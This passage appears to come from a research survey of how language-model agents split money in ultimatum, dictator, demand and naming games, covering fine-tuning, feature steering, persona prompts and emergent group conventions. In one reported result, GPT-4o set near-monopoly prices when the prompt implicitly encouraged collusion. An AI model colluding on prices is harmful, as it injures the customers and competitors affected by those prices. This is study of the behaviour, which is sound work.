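Fine-tuning can also give a model an explicit preference. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) first measured how GPT-4o behaved without this fine-tuning. In their version of the ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between 50 points each and one uneven split, which ranges from 60-40 to 85-15. If the responder rejects the uneven split, both get 10 points. GPT-4o proposed the equal split 96% of the time, compared with 51% for people in the same game.

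The two figures suggest a much stronger norm in GPT-4o, but its stated expectations may also explain the difference. It estimated a 72% chance that the other player would accept a 60-40 split. On that estimate, proposing 60-40 earns an average of 0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 10 = 46 points, less than the 50 from an equal split. The other uneven splits would earn between 37 and 53 points, so by its own estimates GPT-4o never gave up more than about 3 points by splitting equally. The estimates were far too pessimistic, since GPT-4o itself accepted 60-40 every time and people accepted it 96% of the time. GPT-4o may have learned to overestimate how often people reject offers, rather than to strongly dislike unequal ones.

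In Lu and colleagues' game, GPT-4o as responder refused the 85-15 split in 46% of cases, even though refusing left it with 10 points instead of 15. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it had accepted 1 dollar out of 100 every time. Refusing meant losing a third of the offer in Lu's game and all of it in Wang's, but a responder that prefers 1 dollar to nothing should also prefer 15 points to 10.

OpenAI optimised o3-mini and o4-mini for reasoning about science and code. Given the same prompts, these models did the opposite, almost never proposing an equal split and nearly always accepting an uneven one. This fits the idea that reward training on reasoning removes the tendency to split equally, though the models also differ from GPT-4o in other ways, such as size.

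Lu and colleagues summarised the choices with a formula for what an agent values:

(1 − k) × own expected payoff + k × payoff if everyone acted the same way − a × amount behind − b × amount ahead

The weight a measures dislike of having less than the other player, and b measures dislike of having more. The weight k measures what they call Kantian morality, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant's test of asking whether everyone could act by the same rule. They estimated a at 0.04, b at 0.61 and k at 0.05 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10 for people. GPT-4o's choices look like those of an agent that dislikes having more but hardly minds having less. As in Cook and colleagues' formula, a value of b above 0.5 is enough to make giving half worthwhile.

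They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of games they had already solved. One version learned from the choices of a "rational" agent that cares only about its own payoff, and the other from the choices of a "moral" agent that also gives weight to the Kantian test. Each training example included the reasoning that led to the choice.

The moral agent is supposed to propose 60-40 rather than an equal split. Suppose that each player is equally likely to be proposer or responder. Each player then averages 50 points whether everyone proposes and accepts 60-40 or everyone proposes and accepts 50-50. The Kantian test therefore rates the two equally, and self-interest favors 60-40. The test does count against rejecting offers, because each player would get only 10 points if everyone rejected them. Training a model to be moral in this sense could therefore weaken a convention of equal division.

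The rational and moral versions both followed their assigned preferences more consistently than GPT-4o followed any set of preferences. The differences also appeared in a task that was not in the training set, where two firms repeatedly set prices. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, GPT-4o set prices close to a monopolist's, the rational version set lower prices, and the moral version set the lowest. When the prompt stressed competition, the rational version charged the price that theory predicts for competing firms, and the moral version charged less.

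Lu and colleagues also described the two preferences in the system prompt. This changed GPT-4o's average behavior, but they did not consider it sufficient. Their results show that a modest amount of later training can replace a model's usual way of playing, but not where that way of playing came from, since fine-tuning could overwrite a habit from either pretraining or post-training.

### Changing generosity inside a model

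Another way to find the source of an offer is to look at the model's internal activity while it decides. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into a large number of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognizable idea.

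The model played a dictator game in which one word of the prompt was changed to call it either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". On average, it gave away 49.1% of the money when called generous, 22.1% when called selfish, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. For this model, being generous apparently means giving half and hardly ever more.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for features whose activity differed consistently between the two prompts across eight rewordings. They kept 2,048, or about 0.024% of the total. To see what a feature represents, they checked which words it made the model more likely to produce. Some features, related to fairness, favored words such as "split" and "equal", while others, related to self-interest, favored words such as "zero" and "minimal". The fairness features were mostly active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning,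 whereas the self-interest features were also active in more intuitive tasks.

To test whether the features affect the offer, they ran the generous prompt but replaced some features' activity with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the features associated with multi-step reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing those associated with intuitive tasks lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6 points.

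The last step, called steering, works without either word in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues combined the differences in feature activity into one direction, f, for each layer of the model and added a multiple of it to the internal activity h:

h′ = h + s × f

In the dictator game, steering the model towards its generous state (positive s) moved its gifts towards an equal split, while steering it towards its selfish state (negative s) moved them towards zero.

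The same directions, taken only from the dictator game, also changed the model's behavior in other games. In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the model's offers as proposer and the smallest offer it would accept as responder. In a trust game, an investor sends money to a partner, the amount grows, and the partner decides how much to return. As investor, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Positive steering also raised its contributions to a public fund, and negative steering lowered them.

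The ultimatum result best distinguishes a fairness norm from general generosity. A model that had only become more generous should accept lower offers as a responder, since they leave more for the other player. The steered model demanded more, as a player who cares about equal shares would. However, a fairer answer was a larger number in all of these games, so steering might partly make the model name larger sums of money. Zhang and colleagues checked three numerical puzzles that involved no sharing and found almost no change. Asking the dictator how much to keep would be a better test, because a fairer answer would then be a smaller number.

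The experiment can't show which training stage created the features, because it examined only one post-trained model. The features also come from the model's response to the words "generous" and "selfish", so steering may partly reproduce the effect of an instruction. If steering with the same features already raised gifts in the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, post-training would probably have used an existing idea of fair shares instead of creating one.

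### Telling a model to be greedy, fair or selfless

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested instructions more directly in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*. Two copies of a model divided 10 dollars. Each received a short description of greedy, fair and selfless people and was told which of the three it was. The proposer could make up to five offers, and both players got nothing if the responder refused them all. The experiment covered six models, nine pairings of beliefs and five styles of reasoning, with ten games for each combination, or 2,700 games in total. Every player had an assigned belief, so the results don't show how the models bargain by default.

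When both players were fair, they always reached agreement, nearly always on a 50-50 split in the first round. Greedy proposers ended with about 60% to 64% of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues had expected greedy people to keep at least 70%, and they suggest that training for cooperation keeps the models from bargaining as greedily.

The original version also reported that greedy proposers behaved more like greedy people when they departed from their assigned belief. Yadav and colleagues withdrew this finding in October 2026 because it came from an error in their analysis code. The code compared real choices with combinations that never occurred, such as a greedy agent opening with an offer it labeled generous, and treated the missing averages as zeros. In the corrected analysis, greedy agents chose a greedy opening in 896 of 899 games, and following the assigned belief nearly always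 brought them closer to the expected human behavior.

Even the remaining shortfall is weak evidence that later training made the models reluctant to be greedy. The 70% standard is for a greedy person's opening proposal, while the 60% to 64% comes from final outcomes, after up to five rounds of bargaining. A greedy player could open at 80% and settle at 62% after meeting resistance. Yadav and colleagues also did not compare their models with pretrained versions, and they acknowledge that the tendency could have come from pretraining.

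A smaller follow-up covered four newer models, with ten games per condition. The table shows how much of the money greedy proposers kept in completed deals when the prompt didn't ask for explicit reasoning.

| Greedy proposer | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 80% |
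| GPT-5.4 nano | 74% | 83% | 67% |

Yadav and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 50-50 to fair and greedy responders despite its instruction, but their scores show that it reached that split only at the end. Its opening proposals always kept at least 70%, and almost every game lasted all five rounds. The offers that responders rejected averaged about $2.50, which is consistent with Opus first asking for $9 and then coming down $1 per round to $5. A selfless responder accepted the opening proposal, so Opus kept about 90%. Opus didn't know the responder's assigned belief, so this difference probably reflects the responders' behavior rather than a choice by Opus to treat some of them more fairly.

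Round five, the last, is an ordinary ultimatum game, so a greedy proposer who expects the responder to care only about money should offer almost nothing. Opus offered half. It may have treated half as the natural place to settle, or concluded from four refusals that the responder would accept nothing less. It may also have been conceding a little each round and happened to reach half in the last one. Games of three or eight rounds would help separate these explanations, because a proposer that simply concedes a dollar per round would end the shorter game asking for 7 dollars for itself and could ask for less than 5 in the longer one.

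Selfless proposers did not settle at half in the same way. Without explicit reasoning, a selfless Opus offered a fair one all 10 dollars. The fair responder usually refused for several rounds, but the proposer kept offering everything, and the responder eventually accepted. The proposer could have offered an even split in any round, which would have suited the responder's instruction. If two copies of Opus simply fell back on an even split when they disagreed, they should have done so here too.

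## Does repeated interaction create division conventions among models, or wear them away?

Training and instructions shape an agent before it starts bargaining, and agents that bargain repeatedly can also learn from earlier deals. A group of them could settle on a division that no developer or user chose, or drift away from an even split they started with. Economists and philosophers studied this question with simple imaginary agents long before language models existed, and their results suggest what to look for.

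### How half becomes the custom, and how it fails to

In *An evolutionary model of bargaining*, Young (1993) models two large groups, such as landlords and tenants, whose members meet in random pairs and play the Nash demand game. No player cares about fairness. Each looks at a sample of recent deals, assumes the opponent will act like the people in them, and makes the demand that would then earn the most, though players occasionally make mistakes or experiment.

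Many divisions can last for a while in such a population, because each one gives people a reason to expect it again. A run of odd demands occasionally pushes the population from one division to another, and some divisions are harder to dislodge than others. If mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time, in the very long run, at one division. When both sides care only about money and the sum is 100 dollars, it is close to the x that maximises

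x^a × (100 − x)^b

This is Nash's product with weights a and b, which reflect how many past deals each side looks at. The first side's share is a/(a + b). Equally informed sides split the money in half, but if landlords look at twenty deals and tenants at ten, landlords get two thirds. A few unusual demands change a small sample more than a large one, so the less informed side is more easily led to ask for less.

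The philosopher Brian Skyrms assumed even less in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). His players divide a cake using fixed demands and no memory, and demands that earn more than average become more common, as successful traits do in biology. From most starting mixtures, the population ends up demanding half, but from some it gets stuck in a mixture of players who demand more than half and players who demand less.

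Suppose the sum is 10, one third of the population demands 6 and two thirds demand 4. A newcomer demands 5.

| Demand | Earns from a player who demands 4 | Earns from a player who demands 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |

The greedy and modest players both earn 4 on average, so neither kind spreads. If the greedy ones become more common, they clash with each other more often, earn less than 4 and decline again. A newcomer who demands 5 earns less than either kind, so the fairer demand can't spread, even though everyone would earn 5 if the whole population demanded it.

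There are two ways out of the trap. One is for many newcomers to arrive at once. If the others keep their two-to-one ratio, a demand of 5 beats a demand of 4 once more than 40% of the population makes it. The other is for players to meet their own kind more often than chance would have it, which Skyrms also considered. Suppose that with probability r a player meets someone with the same demand, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. This hurts the greedy players, who earn nothing from each other, and the modest share of the original population settles at 2/(3(1 − r)). A rare newcomer who demands 5 then earns

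5r + 5(1 − r) × 2/(3(1 − r)) = 5r + 3.33

which exceeds 4 once r is above about 13%. Language models could plausibly meet this condition, since copies of a popular model will often bargain with each other.

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents that could each demand 30, 50 or 70% of a sum. Each agent remembered the demands of its last several opponents and made the demand that would have earned the most against them, but had a small chance of choosing at random instead. If the agents have no visible differences and never choose at random, the only custom that can sustain itself is for everyone to demand half. In one run with 100 agents, most had learned to demand half after 80 periods.

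In another run, from a different start, some agents were demanding 70 and others 30 by period 150, and individual agents kept switching between the two. An agent that has only met demands of 30 and 70 never has a reason to try 50, because 50 and 70 both succeed only against an opponent demanding 30, and 70 yields more. The agents received about a quarter of the sum on average, half of what they would have got by splitting evenly, and this state lasted for more than a billion periods.

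Axtell and colleagues show that the equal custom is more likely in the long run because it is harder to undo. But even with only ten agents, a memory of 13 opponents and a 10% error rate, moving from the quarrelsome state to equal division took over 100,000 periods on average. The waiting time grows exponentially with both the number of agents and the length of their memories.

They then gave the agents a visible but meaningless tag, such as brown or blue eyes. After a few chance deals, everyone can come to expect blue-eyed agents to get 70 and brown-eyed ones to get 30. A brown-eyed agent who then demands 50 from a blue-eyed one gets nothing. The 70/30 split wastes no money, so agents have no inefficiency to escape by abandoning it. Equal division is again more stable in the very long run, but the unequal custom can outlast any realistic number of deals. *New Insights on the Emergence of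 Classes Model* (Poza, 2011) later replicated the model in detail.

For language models, the tag could be a developer's name or the word "AI". The human players in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment offered less to opponents labeled "AI".

We should apply these theories to language models with some care. Young's agents only react to recent play, but a reasoning model might well think one step further and reply to its opponent's likely reply. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) asks what an agent would gain by doing this. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) showed that a population can also end up at a different division if players depart from custom on purpose, trying only demands that would benefit them if enough others followed. Finally, language models are trained on a great deal of text about fair shares before their first deal, whereas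 the simulated agents had only their own memories to go on.

### Agreeing on a letter

In the best-known experiment on conventions among language models, the agents had no conflict over who got more. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. Two agents, drawn at random, each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the choices and points from its last five interactions.

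The prompt described a 100-round game with a single partner. It didn't say that the partner kept changing or that a group existed, so no agent had a reason to aim for agreement across the group.

The groups nonetheless agreed on a letter. At first several letters were about equally common, and then one spread until every agent used it. This happened with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all 70B, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All except Llama 2 had a shared letter by the fifteenth round of play across the population. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing from lists of up to 26 letters.

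The groups favored some letters over others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, they converged on A because individual agents preferred it from the start. But groups also developed favorites when individual agents showed no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8% of the time on its first move, statistically indistinguishable from an even chance. By its third move, it picked M 56.3% of the time.

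Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the model responds to its own history. After one interaction, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, whichever letter it was. After two failures, it was more likely to return to M than to Q. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry made M more common, so agents that chose M matched more often, which made them more likely to choose it again.

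The same could happen with money. Single-shot tests would miss it, because a model that offers half when asked once may still belong to a group that drifts to another division. The drift could arise if the model, after a failed deal, is more likely to ask for more than to ask for less, or the reverse.

Training after pretraining doesn't seem necessary for the effect. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B, using two random strings. The model was equally likely to choose either string at first, but it strongly preferred one by the second interaction.

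### Did the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the models created anything. They first object that the simulation's code keeps the last matched word after a success, which makes another match on that word more likely. They argue that it is then trivial that agents go on to choose it.

Barrie and Törnberg's second, broader objection is that the scientific literature on coordination games is probably in the training data, so the agents may be reproducing what they have read about how such games go. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and answered correctly that repeating a successful choice was best. Their predictions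 of where the game would converge were less accurate. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the words wouldn't help, because a model can still recognize the structure. They would want to test models on a game they cannot have seen, or to control their training data. They also note a similar problem with human players, since economics students are more likely than others to play the textbook equilibrium.

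In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that the rule helps a pair to agree, but their question was how many pairs with different letters come to agree as a group. Agents that locked in the first letter that worked would make group agreement harder. They also asked several models whether the game was against one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. A model reciting the naming-game literature should have answered a population, since most of that literature is about populations.

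They also point to groups that abandoned an established letter. A few stubborn agents could get the rest to switch, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes changed letters without any stubborn agents. A model following a script towards agreement would have kept the letter everyone already used.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the models could have learned a rule for individual moves rather than a script for the whole game. Under one textbook rule, agents choosing between two letters repeat their choice after a match and switch after a mismatch. When two agents following this rule mismatch, they swap letters and the totals stay the same. When one of them mismatches with a stubborn agent, which never switches, it adopts the stubborn agent's letter. That letter can therefore only spread, so the rule predicts reversals, with a single stubborn agent eventually converting any group.

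The rule also predicts that one stubborn agent is always enough, which is wrong for most of the models tested. These models seem to weigh several past interactions instead of only the last one. So the models may have learned their basic tactic from their training data, but they couldn't have learned from the literature which letter to choose. The letter a group ends up with depends on what happened in that group.

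A footnote in the reply mentions informal tests from early 2024 in which most models, when asked, cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that such leakage may prevent meaningful tests of that game, and say they chose the naming game partly to avoid the problem. This concession matters more for division than for naming, because an equal split is a well-known answer to a well-known experiment, unlike the letter M. Still, a model's statement that it used the literature is no more reliable than its other explanations.

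### When every agent sees the same list

A separate experiment shows how easily shared habits can be mistaken for a new convention. SILICA, Bin Tareaf's set of games, includes a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. A convention counts as formed once 95% of the last 50 interactions match.

Ten of the twelve models formed a convention. Six did so after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the rule can detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept full records for five of these six, and in all five, each of the first twenty interactions was a match, always on the first name in the list. Agents that had never interacted can't have negotiated this, and he at first concluded that they were retrieving an answer.

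Then he noticed that all the agents saw the names in the same order, and that the program substituted the first name whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer. He reran eight models, giving each agent its own random order and replacing unreadable answers with a random name. Seven still formed a convention in every run. The five models that had agreed instantly now needed 75 to 129 interactions, and Gemma 2 9B needed 250 instead of 130. These six settled on the same name as before, so they evidently share a preference for that name as well as for the top of the list. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

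R1-Distill, the only model with reasoning training, formed a convention as fast as before, but on the name E instead of A. The list apparently affected which name it chose but not its ability to agree.

With shuffled lists, most of these groups started with a shared preference, but their members also adjusted to each other to some extent. They were still at least twice as fast as simple programmed agents with no preferences, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions. Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided the problem by shuffling the letters for every agent at every interaction, and their groups did start with many mismatches.

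An even split of money could work like the first name on the list. If copies of one model all demand 50 dollars in the first round, they had the same answer before they interacted, so it isn't a convention they formed with each other. To find out whether they would negotiate one, an experimenter would have to remove what makes 50 obvious, for instance by having them divide items that each side values differently.

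Whether models formed conventions in SILICA also depended on the prompt. Phi-3 mini formed one in 90% of runs when each agent's short personality description was written as a sentence, but never when it was presented as a table. Llama 3.1 8B never formed one in the standard version but always did when its agents were described as self-interested.

### How many stubborn agents it takes

Both experiments tested how firmly a group holds its convention by adding agents that always use a different name. In a similar experiment with people, the group abandoned its convention when players who did this made up about a quarter of the group.

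The models in Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment varied far more. The necessary share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2, a majority. It also depended on the letter, since a group gave up its less favored letter much more readily than its favored one. Llama 3.1 70B gave up the less favored letter on its own.

SILICA tested stubborn groups that made up 10 to 40% of the population. The table shows the smallest of these shares that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

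| Share of stubborn agents | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| Not overturned even at 40% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |

None of these shares falls within the 21 to 25% range that Bin Tareaf takes from the human experiment, though the two models at 20% come close, and the test tried only a few shares. Resistance did not rise or fall steadily with model size, since Qwen3-14B held out longer than both the 8B and 32B versions. In one run that Bin Tareaf follows in detail, six of 24 copies of Qwen3-32B never changed their answer, and all the others had adopted their name after 162 interactions. Each mismatch with one of the six gave the other agent a reason to change.

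### Why a share is harder to agree on than a letter

Agents in the naming game do equally well whichever letter becomes the convention. When agents divide something, one side gets more under a 60-40 custom than under a 50-50 one, so an agent has a reason to promote one custom and resist the other.

A group of identical agents also can't adopt a 60-40 split as easily as it can adopt the letter M, because when two of them meet, something has to determine which one gets 60. It could be a visible tag or a role, such as being the seller or speaking first. Without a tag or role, symmetry favors an equal split, as it does between two copies of a model in a single game, but it doesn't favor any particular letter.

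Stubborn agents have a different effect as well. Suppose that a group divides 10 by always demanding 5 each, and that a share c of its members starts to demand 6 every time. The others still get 5 from each other but nothing from the stubborn ones, so they average 5(1 − c). They could get 4 for certain by demanding 4. This pays better once

5(1 − c) < 4

which means once c exceeds 20%. If the stubborn agents demand 7, the others have to drop to 3 to accommodate them, and c must exceed 40%. A bolder demand therefore needs more supporters.

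The stubborn agents earn nothing until the others begin to give way. Anyone whose agent bargains with real money would have to accept these losses in the hope that others do the same. Even then, the group doesn't settle on 60-40, because once most agents demand 4, any of them can do better by demanding 6, until a third of the group does so. The stubborn agents would have turned an equal convention into the trap, where everyone, including them, earns 4. They would profit in the long run only if the others could recognize them and gave way only to them.

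These calculations assume that agents choose the best reply to what they have seen, but a model might instead follow a custom simply because it is the custom. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, tested which behavior models show when interests conflict. They used the Snowdrift game, in which both players benefit if either does a job. In this version, each player gains $3 if the job gets done, and the job costs $1.50, split between them if both do it. A player does best when the other does all the work.

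Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B were told what percentage of the community thought it good to do the job. With no guidance on why this mattered, the models generally cooperated less as the percentage rose, apparently because they took the community's belief as a sign that the other player would do the work. When the prompt said that the user also cared about conforming and being consistent, cooperation generally rose with the percentage.

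Klingborg and colleagues used single games that didn't involve dividing a sum, and the models read about a community rather than interacting with one. But the result suggests that models may treat a norm as information about what they can get away with. How much this weakens a convention depends on the game. In the Nash demand game, a model that expects the other player to demand half does best by demanding half itself. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who learns that responders accept 30% can gain by offering 30% instead of half. We might therefore expect repeated play to preserve the even split in the first game and wear it away in the second.

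### Ten rounds of the ultimatum game

One large simulation fits the second half of that prediction. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Light Society, a system for simulating large populations with language models. Each agent plays a person, such as a 60-year-old saleswoman in Andorra, whose profile comes from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's circumstances and attitudes. The ultimatum game was a small side experiment with 300 pairs of agents.

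In single-round games, proposers offered 41.0% of the sum on average, very close to the human figure. In ten-round games, the average offer fell from 40.0% in the first round to 26.9% in the last. The share of offers that responders rejected rose to 19% in round seven, then dropped to about 2% by the end.

It looks as if proposers tested how little they could offer, and responders resisted for a while and then gave in. By round ten, the average offer was practically the same as the 27.1% that human responders require on average. We would expect this if the agents were imitating people and the proposers had found their opponents' limits, but it may be a coincidence. Responders also rejected many more low offers than high ones, unlike Qwen3-8B in SILICA, which accepted everything.

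Guan and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with repeated ultimatum experiments on people. However, a fall of 13 percentage points is large compared with the result of Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which experienced players offered only about 3 points less than first-time players. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since having experience with the game isn't the same as making a series of offers to one responder.

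The falling rejection rate has at least two explanations. Responders may have come to see about 27% as the normal offer, which would mean a new, less equal convention had formed. Or they may have stopped rejecting because the game was nearly over and a rejection could no longer win them a better offer later. Giving every agent a new partner after round ten would help distinguish these explanations. Responders who had accepted a new norm should keep accepting 27% from strangers, while those who had stopped rejecting only because the game was ending should start again.

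Guan and colleagues also don't name the model behind this game, and the result may not hold for another one. They used profiles to instruct the agents to act as particular people, so the decline is better evidence of how a model imagines human bargaining than of how it would bargain as itself.

The trend went the other way in a repeated trust game from the same project, where the partner receives three times what the investor sends. The amounts sent and returned both rose over seven rounds between the same two agents. Repetition alone evidently didn't make the agents, mostly played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, less generous. Both sides can gain from growing more generous in the trust game because sending more increases the total, whereas the total in the ultimatum game is fixed, so a proposer can gain only at the responder's expense.

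Repeated demand games don't clearly support the other part of the prediction, that equal splits should survive in them. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ten copies of GPT-3.5 abandoned an equal split that had worked, even though the sensible response to equal demands was to keep making the same demand. GPT-3.5 is an old model that calculates poorly, so a newer one might keep the equal split. Most of the other demand games in this literature involve fixed pairs over five or ten rounds, in which two agents can learn to get along without forming a convention that either would apply to a stranger.

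Axtell and colleagues' simulation would be a good design to copy. Each agent would meet a new partner in every round, remember its own recent deals, and demand 30, 50 or 70. Some groups would contain copies of one model and others a mixture of developers' models. Another version could show agents a meaningless tag to see whether an unequal custom forms around it.

### Memory in the prompt and memory in the weights

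The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same throughout the naming games. A surrounding program wrote each agent's last five interactions into its prompt. If the program deleted that text, the agent would go back to choosing Q and M about equally often, even if its group had firmly settled on M.

A convention of this kind is therefore fragile when agents keep short records. Suppose 90% of a group demand 5 of 10 and 10% demand 6. An agent that chooses the best reply to what it remembers will switch from 5 to 4 when more than a fifth of its remembered opponents demanded 6. If it remembers five opponents, two such demands are enough, and it will have met at least two about 8% of the time. If it remembers 50, it needs at least eleven, which happens less than 1% of the time. Longer records protect an equal convention from chance runs of unusual demands, but they also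 protect an unequal one, which is why waiting times grew so quickly in Axtell and colleagues' simulation.

But the convention can outlast any individual agent, because a new agent with an empty memory soon meets others that follow it and picks it up from them. An operator could also skip this process by filling the agents' memories in advance, as Flint Ashery and colleagues did in their tests of stubborn minorities. Every agent in those tests began with a memory that contained only successful matches on one letter.

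A model's weights still affect how it interprets that history. Llama 3.1 70B drifted away from its less favored letter even when every interaction in its memory was a success with that letter. A group that starts with a history of 60-40 deals should drift back to half if models have a similarly strong preference for equal shares, and stay at 60-40 if they simply follow precedent. Unlike a first-round offer, this test would measure how strongly training favors half when experience points elsewhere.

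A custom could also get from the prompt into the weights. A developer might train its next model on records of past negotiations, as Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 on DeepSeek-R1's, or reward it for the deals it makes with other agents. Every new copy would then start with the custom and bring it to agents that had never seen it. An experimenter can test for this by clearing an agent's history and checking whether its first demand still follows the custom.

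## Is a habit of equal division good for the people the agents represent?

An agent that divides equally out of habit is dividing money that belongs to the person it represents. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. By that standard, an agent should offer half if that serves its principal, but not for the other side's sake.

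### What a principal gains from the habit

An agreed rule saves most of the time spent bargaining. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal, but they lasted 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. With the discount factors in the prompt, the delay destroyed 21 to 34% of the greatest possible surplus. Suppose two agents can halve a surplus of 100 dollars at once and get 50 each. If they bargain instead, at most one of them can do better than that, and it would need more than 63% of the remaining 79 dollars if delay destroys 21, or more than about 76% of the remaining 66 if delay destroys 34.

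Real delays between machines probably reduce the surplus much less, since a round takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, not an estimate of the loss from waiting. Some of the extra rounds were also useful. Flagship models bargained for longer than the weakest ones (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus instead of 91.0%, apparently because they used rejected proposals to search for better contracts. An agent that settles for an equal split of the first contract proposed would skip that search.

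A shared rule also stops agents from arguing indefinitely. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models haggled over electronics, vehicles and real estate for up to 30 rounds. Some buyers kept pressing for a lower price until the rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its lowest. A principal who knows that the agent will settle for half the surplus can also predict roughly what a deal will bring.

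Predictability helps most when the other side expects the same division, and little is known about what people expect from models. The closest evidence comes from a guessing game in which players don't divide a surplus. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, asked 72 students to pick numbers from 0 to 100 in groups of three. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won 3 pounds, and players who tied shared the prize. If all three reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all choose 0.

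The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Practice may explain part of these differences, because the students always played against people first. Of the eleven who chose 0 against the models, six expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. Both models chose 50. Nobody made or refused an offer, so we can't infer that people expect a model to propose half. Barak and Costa-Gomes call for similar experiments with bargaining games.

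### People with weaker agents

If both agents always halved the surplus, it wouldn't matter which was the better negotiator. Zhu and colleagues measured how much it matters when agents haggle freely. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and the comparison covers 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
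|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

Buyers with weaker agents thus paid up to about 2% more, and the two weakest buyers got only about half the discount that DeepSeek-R1 got from the same seller. Sellers lost more, with prices falling by up to 14%. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports this as a loss of up to 14% of profit, but profit must have fallen by a larger percentage than price. If goods cost a seller 70 dollars and the price drops from 100 to 86, the profit drops from 30 dollars to 16.

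A habit of splitting equally would protect users with weaker agents only if the stronger agents had it too, and people who pay for a better agent presumably want it to use its advantage. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 bargained hardest and still closed the most deals, so these people wouldn't have to accept more failed deals in return.

Weak agents also make mistakes that no rule of division would prevent. Stanford HAI describes an agent that agreed to pay 900 dollars for a phone when its user wanted to spend 500. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the stronger tiers. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check of the profit before a weak agent can sign, which protects its user however the opponent behaves. The weak models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment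 are now several generations old, so the gap between today's cheap and expensive agents may well differ.

### Half of the wrong quantity

If a principal has a good outside option, halving the whole sum can leave them worse off than no deal would. Halving the surplus avoids this, but only if the other side believes what the agent says about the outside option, and every bargainer has a reason to exaggerate.

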